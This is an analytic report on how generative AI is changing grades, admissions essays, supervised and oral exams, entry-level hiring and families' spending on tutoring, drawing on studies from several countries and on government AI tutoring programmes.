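The exact marks are a little more useful, since Ana still scores higher than Ben 71% of the time, down from more than 99% before AI. To tell them apart as well as it used to, the university needs evidence from work the assistant can't do for Ben, such as a supervised exam. Both families then have a new reason to spend money preparing for that exam.

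### Grades before and after ChatGPT

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three research teams have tested whether grades rose more in courses where AI could do more of the graded work. *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (Chirikov, 2026) covers 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a Texas university. *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) compares courses at an Israeli university that rely heavily on take-home work with courses that hardly use it. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1,391 courses at a university in the American Midwest.

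| University | Work that AI could do | Change in courses with more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (Chirikov) | Writing and coding | 13 percentage points more A grades |
| Israel (Hausman and colleagues) | Mainly essays, projects and take-home exams | Average up 0.6 to 1.3 marks out of 100, and 30% fewer fails |
| Midwest (Zumel Dumlao and colleagues) | Anything students do out of the teacher's sight | No clear change, and at most 0.11 grade points out of 4 |

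The Texas figure compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks with a course that has none. Such work made up only 24% of tasks in the average course, which implies a smaller rise of about 3 percentage points. Nearly all of the rise came in courses where homework counted for more than usual. If AI had helped students learn, grades should have risen in exam-heavy courses too, so Chirikov seems right to conclude that AI was doing some of the homework.

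Zumel Dumlao and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that the Israeli estimates lose statistical significance in the strictest comparisons and that effects of this size are a fraction of the gap between adjacent letter grades. But their archive of syllabi leaves out some of the university's largest programs, including computer science, where AI can do much of the homework. They also accept that most of their estimates are too imprecise to differ clearly from the other two.

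Average grades are a poor guide to whether grades have become less informative, because they can rise without changing how students rank. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore checked whether students with higher test scores before college still got higher grades. They found that this link was as strong as before ChatGPT, even in the courses most open to AI. Hausman and colleagues, by contrast, report that students' rankings became less consistent.

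Grades were also becoming less informative long before ChatGPT. At Harvard, 24% of grades were As in 2005 and about 60% were in 2025, according to figures Chirikov cites, and students had ChatGPT for only the last three of those years. On this evidence, AI had made grades somewhat less informative by 2025, but most of the information remained.

### When homework stops matching exams

Evidence from single courses looks worse. *Argus* (2026) describes a tool that scores homework for signs of AI use. In spring 2022 and 2023, these scores were almost unrelated to students' exam results. By spring 2026, students whose homework showed more signs of AI use tended to do worse on exams, with correlations of about −0.52 on both midterms and −0.31 on the final. This doesn't prove that AI held them back, because weak students may turn to AI more.

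*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compares homework and exam marks in three courses at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Homework marks predicted exam marks to some extent in business calculus, but the link collapsed in the more advanced courses. Requiring handwritten homework made little difference, presumably because students can copy out an AI's solution by hand. The study covers only two semesters, so it can't show how well homework predicted exam results before AI.

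Not every course shows this pattern. In a computing course that allowed AI on assignments, *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.012) between students' reported AI use on the first assignment and their scores on a written in-class quiz. Students may not have reported their AI use accurately, but they also knew a quiz was coming, which gave them a reason to understand what they handed in.

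The best-known case is an economics course at Brown University. In spring 2026 the professor, Roberto Serrano, set a take-home midterm for the first time, and enrolment rose from the usual 30 or so to 86. The average midterm mark was 96. After he announced a supervised final, 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam. The average for the 59 who took it fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final (Topaz and Bahl, 2026, *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*).

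The change in students' ranking matters more than the fall in the average. If the final had just been harder, students who did best on the midterm should still have tended to do best on the final. Topaz and Bahl estimate that the correlation between the two marks should have been between 0.4 and 0.7, but it was 0.06. An employer who saw only the midterm marks would have learned almost nothing about who would do well under supervision. The students may have used AI on the midterm, or the final may have tested quite different material. We can't tell from the marks alone which explanation is right, or whether any particular student cheated.

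*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) follows a compulsory organisational theory course in Norway that replaced its take-home exam with a supervised one in 2025. The failure rate jumped from between 3% and 6% to 18.4%, while the share of top grades hardly changed. The paper suggests that AI had been helping weak students pass. But the failure rate was already low in 2021 and 2022, before students had ChatGPT, so most of the jump probably comes from students having no notes and much less time, rather than from losing AI.

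### Application essays and cover letters

Admissions essays are even more exposed to AI use than coursework because applicants write them unsupervised. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. The program banned AI, and applicants signed a statement that they hadn't used it. In 2025, 56% of applicants still submitted at least one essay that detection software classified as mainly AI-written. The software classified almost no essays from before ChatGPT that way, so false positives can't explain much of the figure.

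Admissions essays improved after ChatGPT, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. Yet applicants who used AI were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to get in than similar applicants who didn't. Admissions officers didn't run detection software, but in an experiment they often recognised AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they suspected. Their judgments were far from reliable, as detection software classified nearly a third of the essays they thought more likely to be AI-written as human or mixed. Some applicants who didn't use AI are probably penalised too.

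The penalty for using AI may be larger for poorer applicants. According to the admissions website GradPilot, *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81,663 college admissions essays and estimated that AI wrote about 10% of the text in poorer applicants' essays and 8% in richer applicants'. At those levels, the reported penalties work out at roughly 18% lower odds of admission for poorer applicants and 7% for richer ones. This is a correlation, and something else about the applicants may explain it. One possibility is that officers find polished prose more surprising from a poor applicant. AI models tend to write like students from well-off families. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a program trained to guess applicants' backgrounds attributed 74% to 90% of AI-written essays to students whose parents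 had been to college. The true share among applicants was about half.

Hiring shows more clearly what selectors lose when writing takes little effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Before AI, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who wrote such proposals were more likely to finish the job. After AI writing tools spread, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

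Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market without any written signal, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Universities would probably lose less by ignoring essays, because they also have transcripts, references and often test scores. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, the information employers could see besides the proposal explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

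### Supervised exams

Universities have started to replace work that AI can do. Princeton scheduled 168 take-home final exams in spring 2025 and 49 a year later, according to figures that Topaz and Bahl cite.

A supervised exam measures what a student can do alone in two or three hours, but not whether they can research a question for a month or fix a bad first draft. Luck and nerves also affect the result more, especially when one exam decides the whole grade. Even before AI, supervised and unsupervised tests ranked people rather differently. Topaz and Bahl review earlier research in which the same people's scores in the two settings correlated at only 0.58.

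Exams cost money for rooms, invigilators and markers. AI could reduce the cost of marking, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reported research that found AI models too unreliable to judge student performance. If AI raised every mark equally, students' ranking would not change, so the danger is that it raises some marks more than others.

Families can easily buy preparation for a written exam, because past papers show what to expect. In England, tutoring more than doubles in the year pupils take their GCSEs, which are mostly supervised exams. AI tutors offer much cheaper practice, and the trial of Medly suggests it works.

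### Oral exams

In an oral exam, a student has to explain an answer and respond to questions that no AI assistant could have fully prepared them for. Chirikov found no rise in grades in courses with more oral presentations, which suggests that AI helps less with work that students perform in person.

The main drawback of oral exams is the time they take teachers. Examining 200 students for twenty minutes each takes about 67 hours, and a second examiner doubles that. Without one, the grade depends on a single person, who may ask some students harder questions or mistake confidence for knowledge. Short written quizzes on each assignment, like those in the computing course, serve some of the same purpose and can be given to a whole class at once.

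Families can also buy preparation for oral exams. Oxford and Cambridge interview many of their applicants, and private companies sell practice interviews. Some children also get years of practice from parents who discuss ideas with them at dinner. A voice assistant could offer other children something similar, and ChatGPT's $8 plan includes more conversation than most of them would need.

### Less coursework and fewer top grades

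Teachers can also keep coursework but count it for less. At the Midwestern university, courses relied most on unsupervised work during the pandemic and have since moved partway back towards supervised assessment. In Israel, Hausman and colleagues found that teachers had hardly adjusted, even though every student surveyed was using AI by autumn 2024. Some Harvard professors have instead redesigned their assignments to require more analysis and make it harder to rely on AI, as Lamb reported in *How to teach in era of AI, grade inflation* (2026).

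Giving coursework less weight in grades costs almost nothing to administer, but students may then put less work into long projects, which teach things that exams don't. The effect on fairness is mixed. Richer students could get help with coursework from parents and tutors long before ChatGPT, and making coursework count for less removes that advantage. But AI also removes it in a way, by giving similar help to students who had none.

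A limit on top grades directly reduces the bunching. Princeton tried this from 2004 to 2014, with a target of 35% for grades in the A range. If the teacher in the example of Ana and Ben can give only one A, Ana gets it 71% of the time. The A is then a better guide than when most students get one (56%), but a much worse one than before AI. A limit can stop teachers from giving everyone the same grade, but it can't recover differences that AI has already removed from the essays. Hausman and colleagues found no clear rise in average grades in courses that adjust marks to a standard distribution, but that shows only that the adjustment holds the average down.

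Limits on grades also change which courses students choose, according to earlier research that Chirikov cites. When only a fixed share of a class can get an A, the A becomes scarce in the same way as a university place. Even if every student learns more, the number of As stays the same, so the limit brings the positional race into the classroom.

### The return of admissions tests

Selective American universities dropped their testing requirements during the pandemic and have now largely restored them. In June 2026 Columbia became the last Ivy League university to do so, as Leton reported in *Columbia becomes last Ivy to reinstate standardized test scores requirement post-COVID* (2026). Notre Dame announced in September that it would do the same for students entering in 2028, according to the university's *Notre Dame to reinstate standardized testing requirement for fall 2028 applicants*.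 The University of California is reconsidering its refusal to consider scores after more than 3,000 of its science and engineering faculty signed a letter, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC’s consideration of standardized testing return raises preparedness questions* (2026).

Columbia said test scores help predict how students will do, and the Californian faculty worried about students who arrive unprepared in math and writing. AI was not the main reason these universities gave, but supervised tests become more valuable as grades and essays become less informative, whatever the reason for bringing them back.

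The SAT and ACT measure a narrow range of reading and math skills. They cost universities little because applicants pay the testing companies, and they hold all applicants to the same standard, unlike grades from different schools. But they distinguish poorly among the strongest applicants. Among students Columbia admitted who submitted SAT scores, the median was 1540 out of 1600, so half were within 60 points of the maximum. At that level, a careless mistake or two can matter as much as a real difference in ability.

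Families have paid for test preparation for decades, and requiring a test gives more of them a reason to pay. AI may reduce the advantage they get from paying. If AI tutors match human experts on the SAT, as they did on GRE questions in Northcutt and colleagues' trial, a poor student can get much of the benefit for almost nothing. Every applicant may then need to spend hours preparing.

### Tasks that allow AI

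Schools could instead let students use AI and grade what they produce with it. *Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* argues that many graduates will use AI at work, so a test without it may poorly predict how well they will do their jobs. The paper mainly criticizes courses that tolerate AI without saying so, because nobody can then tell what the grade certifies.

A good task that allows AI measures whether a student can choose a worthwhile question, spot a faulty answer and improve on what the AI produces. Teachers don't have to police a ban, but such tasks are hard to design. If the AI's first attempt already deserves an A, Ana and Ben get the same grade and the teacher learns nothing about either. Teachers would have to keep making the task harder as the models improve, and a harder task may leave weak students with nothing to contribute.

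Money could also buy a direct advantage. Suppose Ben's family pays for an assistant that writes essays worth 95, while Ana uses the free one and improves its essay to 92. Ben would get the higher mark about two times in three, although Ana is the better writer. Such a gap seems unlikely for an ordinary essay, since the free and $20 versions of ChatGPT are fairly close in accuracy. It seems more likely for a project that lasts a whole term, because a student could use the much higher limits of the expensive plans to try many approaches and keep the best.

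### Choosing between two advantages

Schools therefore face a dilemma. If they supervise exams, no one gains by having AI write the work, but tutoring, including tutoring by AI, becomes more valuable. If they allow AI, tutoring may matter less, but students with better AI, or more practice using it, may have an advantage.

AI can shift competition towards exams even if schools don't change how they assess students. Suppose that coursework and a supervised exam each count for half of a grade, and that AI brings everyone's coursework up to 90. The exam then determines the entire ranking, even though it still counts for only half of the grade. Families who notice this will shift their money and their children's time towards the exam.

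Supervised exams still look like the better way to decide who gets a scarce place, because preparing for a chemistry exam teaches students some chemistry, while competing over AI-written essays teaches them very little. But exams may also lead to long hours of study, as in South Korea. Cheap AI tutors make this competition fairer to students with less money, but they don't shorten those hours.

When an exam allows AI, schools can give every candidate the same model, on school computers and with the same time limit, so that families can't buy a better one for the exam. Students will still differ in their experience with AI, which seems to help slightly. Hausman and colleagues compared students who took introductory courses open to AI before ChatGPT arrived with students who took them afterwards. In their second year, those with AI experience scored about 0.9 marks out of 100 higher in courses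 where they could use it and about 0.5 lower in courses where they couldn't, though the second difference could be due to chance. If schools let students practise with the exam's model beforehand, everyone should be able to gain most of the advantage that comes from experience.

Another proposal is to test a wider range of skills, for example with a written paper, a practical and a short oral exam. Drilling for one kind of question would then earn fewer marks, and preparing for all the tests would come closer to learning the subject. But a wider range also gives richer families more things to pay for. American colleges consider sports, music and volunteering, and parents compete over those too. The proposal works best if the added skills are ones that schools teach to everyone, such as carrying out an experiment and explaining the result, because private lessons then add less to what a child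 learns at school.

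## How AI changes what a good degree is worth

How hard families compete for a university place depends on how much better off a child is with it than without it. In the two-student contest, halving the value of the place halved effort and cut spending to a quarter. The general level of pay matters much less. If AI raised every graduate's salary by $10,000, a place at a better university would be worth no more than before.

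AI could widen the gap by raising pay for the most skilled people, or by removing the junior jobs that other graduates relied on. It could narrow the gap by helping weaker workers do nearly as well as strong ones, or by making employers care less about degrees.

A fall in the number of good jobs could raise or lower the value of a selective degree. Suppose a good job pays $90,000 and an ordinary one $50,000, and that 70% of graduates from selective universities get a good job, compared with 30% of other graduates. The selective degree is then worth an average of $16,000 a year, which is 40% of the $40,000 pay gap. If AI halves everyone's chances, to 35% and 15%, the degree is worth only $8,000. But if employers cut back mainly on graduates of ordinary universities, so that the chances become 60% and 10%, it is worth $20,000. Families would then compete harder for the selective degree even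 though it leads to a good job less often than before.

### When each skill point is worth more than the last

The economist Wolfgang Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, argues that technology has been raising the stakes for fifty years. His model starts from a simple formula:

pay = A × e^(c × skill)

A is a baseline, and c measures how strongly technology rewards skill. Each extra point of skill raises pay by the same percentage, so it adds more dollars to the pay of people who are already highly skilled.

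Kuhle assumes that skill is distributed like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The value of c then depends only on the ratio of mean to median income. In 2024 dollars, median American household income rose from $58,000 in 1975 to $83,000 in 2024, while the mean rose from $68,000 to $121,000. The ratio of mean to median rose from 1.17 to 1.46, which raises c from 0.0376 to 0.0579, so one more point of skill added 3.8% to pay in 1975 and 6% in 2024.

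| Skill level | Value of one more point in 1975 | Value of one more point in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | $1,470 a year | $2,918 a year |
| 100 | $2,583 a year | $6,955 a year |
| 115 | $4,541 a year | $16,576 a year |
| 130 | $7,981 a year | $39,507 a year |

The reward doubled for people who scored 85 and rose nearly fivefold for people who scored 130. If parents respond to rewards like these, those with the ablest children will probably spend the most, as they do in South Korea.

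Steep rewards alone don't make the spending wasteful. If pay reflects only what people can do, a family that pays for more skill benefits without taking anything from others. Kuhle gets a positional race by also assuming that part of pay comes from outdoing other people. He has in mind firms with monopoly profits, such as search engines and social media platforms, where the best candidates win a share of profits that someone would have earned anyway.

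Suppose a child can expect to earn $100,000 a year, and half the reward for skill comes from being ahead of the average. A course that adds one point of skill is worth $6,000 a year to a family that buys it alone. If every family buys it, the average also rises by a point, and each child earns about $3,000 more a year. Ignoring interest, each family would pay up to $240,000 for the extra earnings it expects over a 40-year career, but would gain about $120,000 if every family bought the course.

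The size of the waste depends entirely on that half, which Kuhle never estimates. If all pay came from people's own skill, the figures in the table would be the same and no one would be overspending. The figures show how strong the incentive to gain skill might be, but not how much of the resulting competition is positional.

### Is a skill point really worth $16,600?

The figures look far too high. Kuhle has no data on individuals' IQ and pay, and he attributes all differences in household income to skill. His model implies that a person one standard deviation above average in skill would earn 2.4 times as much as an average person in 2024. But income also depends on luck, health, inheritance, location and whether the household has two earners. If the correlation between IQ and the logarithm of income were 0.3, instead of the 1 that his model implies, an extra IQ point would add less than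 2% to pay, instead of 6%.

Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, compared individual Americans' test scores and incomes and found that each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. Adjusting for other factors may have hidden some of skill's effect on income, but probably not enough to explain such a wide difference.

Kuhle's figures also average over a wide range of possible outcomes. A person "at 115" in the table expects to reach 115 but could easily end up at 100 or 130, and the chance of a very high income raises the average. For someone certain to be at 115, the same coefficients give about $3,900 in 1975 and $11,400 in 2024.

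Applying the figures to tutoring gives absurd results. In trials, a good human tutor raises test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. If tutoring raised skill on Kuhle's scale by the same 0.3 standard deviations, or 4.5 points, a student at 115 would earn over $70,000 a year more with a tutor. In Dongwoo Kim's Korean data, higher spending on private lessons was associated with almost no difference in wages at age 29.

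Kuhle could reply that IQ stands in for a broader skill that includes everything that raises a person's earnings. The formula would then fit almost by definition, but nobody could say how many points of this skill a tutor or a year of college adds. His estimate of what college is worth assumes that a year adds 1 to 5 IQ points, so it depends on IQ in the literal sense.

IQ is also an awkward measure of skill because test designers rescale the scores to keep the average at 100, so a score shows a person's rank. Moving from 115 to 116 means moving from about the 84th percentile to the 86th. If AI tutors taught every child more, the average IQ score on a newly scaled test would still be 100. The table might therefore show the value of knowing more or the value of overtaking 1.6% of the population, which have very different implications for a positional race.

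Kuhle's numbers do not support one of his bleaker results, that families could rationally spend more on education than the median person goes on to earn. The result holds when c is close to 1, and he puts c at 0.058. In the example he uses for the proof, where a family must multiply its spending by about 2.7 to gain one more point, the best amount to spend in 2024 would be roughly 8% of median income.

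However, the rise in inequality behind the model is real. In the distributions Kuhle fits, a household one standard deviation above the middle was about $44,000 a year ahead of the median in 1975 and $115,000 ahead in 2024. Parents can see without a theory of skill that ending up near the top matters more than it did. These figures don't show how much a good degree helps someone get there. Kuhle also extends the trend to 2073, when a point at 115 would be worth $287,000 a year. That assumes AI will reward skill as the technology of the last fifty years did, which it may not.

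### Does AI help weaker or stronger workers more?

If AI helps weaker workers most, c should fall, and so should the reward for being a little more skilled than others. Several early studies found that AI did help weaker workers most. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks. ChatGPT cut the time they took by about 40% and raised quality by 18%, and weaker writers gained most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents improved by 34%, while the best agents hardly improved.

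*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2023) reports the opposite result from an experiment that gave some small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15%, and those that had been struggling did about 8% worse. The type of task probably explains the difference. A support agent needs a good answer to a customer's question, which the AI can supply. A business owner has to decide which problem to ask about and which advice to follow, and the AI helped less with that.

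These experiments used models that are several years old. As AI does more of the work itself, people spend more of their time choosing tasks and checking results, so the Kenyan experiment may be the better guide. If fluency with AI matters more than grades in ordinary jobs, as it did in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, employers should give less weight to degrees and more to how well applicants work with AI. But universities could respond by teaching that skill, and selective ones might teach it better.

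Even when AI makes workers more equal, weaker workers may not benefit. An employer whose novices work nearly as well as its experts can replace experts with novices, or it can stop hiring novices and have AI and a few experts do all the work. Evidence from customer support suggests the second. Novices in that job gained a lot from AI, yet it is one of two jobs that SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, uses to illustrate young workers losing ground while employment among older workers held steady or grew.

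### Jobs for young people since 2022

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do. Since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

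Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and basic pay did not adjust. People who lose the race are therefore worse off than before, mainly because they are less likely to get a job at all. The decline in young people's employment is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Where AI mostly supports workers, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced people.

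When the first version of the study appeared in 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates rather than AI for the gap between exposed and unexposed occupations, according to Fortune (2026). That explanation is less convincing now because the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The two groups of occupations also moved apart at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

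The decline also shrinks after allowing for how much education each occupation requires. This makes the effect of AI harder to isolate, but it may be the most relevant result for families because it suggests that some of the decline is in jobs that need a degree, whatever the reason. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that AI replaces knowledge people can write down, which they call "the core of formal education", more easily than knowledge gained from experience. If so, what students learn for exams may be losing value at work just as supervised exams become more important for getting into university.

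France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in occupations exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and March 2026, it fell 28% in those occupations for people aged 21 to 29, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed occupations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year. The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations narrows with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

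Young French workers in exposed occupations are also leaving permanent jobs 23% less often. Total employment at firms that use AI heavily is about the same as at other firms. Some of the fall in hiring may therefore reflect people staying in their jobs, which leaves fewer vacancies. Whatever the cause, getting a first job matters more for someone about to graduate, because those who get one are more likely to stay in it, and anyone who misses out waits longer for another chance.

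In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, for young workers or anyone else, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The monthly hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen further in the second group. The hiring rate in coding jobs did drop, from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and firms may have hired too many people then.

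The Canadian age group is probably too broad to show much about graduates. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market is concentrated among teenagers, few of whom compete for graduate jobs. The Bank of Canada also reports that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others, though it says this began in 2019, well before ChatGPT.

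Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring in some white-collar jobs. But they compare occupations, while the value of a selective degree depends on how graduates of different universities fare. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) come closer to measuring that. They tracked 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and found that firms adopting AI sharply slowed their junior hiring from early 2023, while senior employment kept growing. According to AI World, the slowdown affected people with mid-tier educational backgrounds more than those above or below them.

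If that pattern lasts, a student who just misses a top university and goes to a middling one will lose more than before, so competition for the top places should intensify. A student choosing between a middling university and a weak one will have less to gain from the better of the two, so the student's family might reasonably spend less on tutoring.

### Where students go instead

Students have noticed the change in technology jobs. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell more than 12% in a year, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Over two years, the field's undergraduate programs have lost 18% of their students and its graduate programs 27%. AI is not the only reason for the graduate decline. Master's enrolment is falling overall, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady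 as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also cites costs and new limits on federal student loans.

Few students seem to be giving up on college. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6% in autumn 2026. Americans say they think less of college than they used to, but Barshay (2026) points out in *Americans may have soured on college* that they keep enrolling. Some students may be moving towards cheaper and less competitive options, since community colleges were the only type of college that grew. These colleges admit almost anyone, so students who choose them over a four-year university have, in a sense, stopped competing. The figures don't show whether any of these students would otherwise have studied computer science.

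The effect on the race depends on which degrees those students choose. Universities can expand a computer science program quickly by hiring lecturers and adding classes, and many did when demand was growing. Medical schools can't expand nearly as fast because they need hospitals to train students in and often need government permission. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 2,000 medical school places and 50,000 plan to study computer science. If 12% of the second group apply to medicine instead, there are 16,000 applicants, and the chance of a place falls from 20% to 12.5%. On the earlier scale, where luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the admission cutoff rises by about 3 points if the newcomers are as well prepared as everyone else. Every applicant, including those who had always wanted to be doctors, then has to study more to have the same chance of a place as before.

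The enrolment figures don't show such a move yet, but the incentives favour it. The French analysis rates jobs that require physical presence or human contact as less exposed to AI, and medicine requires both. Licensing also limits who can compete with doctors for work. If pay or security falls in unlicensed professions, a place at medical school becomes worth more even if doctors' pay stays the same. The same goes for secure public-sector jobs, which are already among the prizes in Dongwoo Kim's model of South Korea.

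Nursing and skilled trades are also hard to do from a screen, and people generally qualify for them by meeting a fixed standard. A student who chose to become an electrician instead of a programmer would ease competition for university places. Parents who have spent years paying for tutors may be slow to accept that choice, especially if doctors still earn much more than electricians.

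## Free or subsidised AI tutors for every student

If a good AI tutor costs little to run, a government could give one to every student. Human tutoring has always been too expensive for that. The cheapest version in the American trial by Bhatt and colleagues cost about $1,200 a student. At that price, tutoring the 450,000 pupils England hopes to reach with AI would cost $540 million a year. In Tennessee, Khanmigo produced similar gains and added about $15 a student to schools' costs, which would come to less than $7 million for the same number of pupils. The Tennessee schools already had the staff, so a country that had to hire them would pay more.

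Free tutors would remove the price barrier that keeps poorer families out. Students would also keep whatever they learned, even if nobody's rank changed.

### What families could still buy

Equal access may not end the race. Suppose the two families competing for a medical school place each get the $500 tutor free. The odds are still even, and each family saves $500. But either family could now spend that money on a human tutor who checks the child's work. If the human tutor also raised the chance of winning from 50% to 80%, hiring one would make sense for a family that valued the place at more than about $1,700, and the race would start again. If the free tutor had already taught most of what there was to teach, a human tutor might raise the chance only to 55%, and the family would have to value the place at more than $10,000.

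Plenty of families value a medical school place that highly, but fewer would pay as much for a slightly better university. A free tutor therefore slows the race most when other help adds little to it. Better software probably adds little now, since the free and $20 versions of ChatGPT are fairly similar. A quiet room, a parent who understands the homework or an adult who makes a tired child try again may add more, and no government can copy those for every child as it can software. Students can also work longer. In the tournament model, giving the poorer student the same AI raised the two students' combined spending from 28 to 50.

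### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's AI Leap, a public-private partnership, gave nearly 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 free access to ChatGPT, according to PCWPlus' *Ingyenes ChatGPT hozzáférést biztosít húszezer diáknak Észtország*. The programme's student app, Iti, is meant to teach, and *Un ChatGPT que fa preguntes, l'estratègia d'Estònia per integrar la IA* (Fàbregas Gomis, 2026) describes it as a ChatGPT that asks questions.

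In early 2024, 90% of Estonian upper secondary students had already used AI for learning, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). The program could therefore change how students used AI more than whether they used it.

The first results are not encouraging. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on its work with governments, reports that 182 users gave Iti an average rating of 3.07 out of 5. The share of users who would warn others off the app was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share who would recommend it. Students may dislike Iti because it makes them think, when ordinary ChatGPT would give them the answer immediately. It may also not be very good. Only test scores could show whether it is, and the report has none. OpenAI, which supplies the technology, accepts that sign-ups, use and satisfaction are not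 evidence of learning, and recommends independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse.

Free accounts did not give every student the same opportunity. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) reports that interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools found a wide gap between the schools. At some, people did not know how to create an account or change a password.

In autumn 2026, AI Leap expanded to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach younger pupils. Basic school pupils cannot use Iti yet, and the program is training their teachers first, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026). Some critics think this is too cautious, since the program's director says these pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

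### England's plan for disadvantaged pupils

England's program is at an earlier stage. In January 2026, the UK government promised schools AI tutors by the end of 2027 to help pupils whose families can't afford private tutors (*450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*). It said only a quarter of disadvantaged pupils get at least a grade 5 in both English and maths at GCSE, compared with more than half of other pupils.

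Unequal tutoring can explain very little of that gap. In the Sutton Trust's survey, pupils from the best-off households were only 7 percentage points more likely to have had a tutor than those from the worst-off. If a tutor raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations (SD), this difference would put richer pupils only about 0.02 SD ahead on average, while the GCSE gap is about 0.7 SD. A free tutor could close much more of the gap only if disadvantaged pupils gained more from it than everyone else. However, the government wants the tools to help all pupils, including the most able, and in Sierra Leone stronger students gained the most.

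The UK government offered up to eight companies £300,000 each to develop AI tutors for English, maths, science and languages in Years 9 and 10, according to *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. The total of up to £2.4 million is about £5 for each disadvantaged pupil the government hopes to reach, though it pays for design and testing rather than years of use. Each bidder had to work with three or four schools that had above-average rates of disadvantage, according to DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*. This should at least stop companies from designing tutors only for pupils who already do well.

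Eight bidders won contracts in June, and the program is still in its "discovery" phase, according to the government's page on it, *AI Classroom Tutors*. Google has since left and been replaced by the consulting firm PA Consulting, Kenney (2026) reported in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*. Kenney (2026) also reported, in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, that private tutors worry the tools will lack human oversight. The tutors have an obvious interest, but the trials in which children ignored unsupervised software suggest that their concern is reasonable.

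Education researcher Ben Williamson objects that the government already expects to expand the tools nationwide and leaves little room to debate whether it should (Downes, 2026, *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*). The evidence may also arrive late. The EEF, a charity that funds trials in English schools, plans three randomised trials for spring and summer 2027. One will compare Gemini's guided learning mode with pupils' usual support over six weeks of maths homework. Another will compare guided AI, ordinary AI and no AI for science revision. These trials should show whether guidance helps pupils learn, but they are too short to show whether parents respond by buying more tutoring.

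### South Korea's AI textbooks

In March 2025, the South Korean government introduced AI textbooks, which adjusted exercises to each pupil's level. Teachers and parents complained that the government had rushed the textbooks into schools without good evidence that they improved learning, and worried about screen time and pupils' data. The Democratic Party shared these objections and won the presidency that June. In August the National Assembly, where the party had a majority, reclassified the textbooks as educational material, which schools do not have to adopt.

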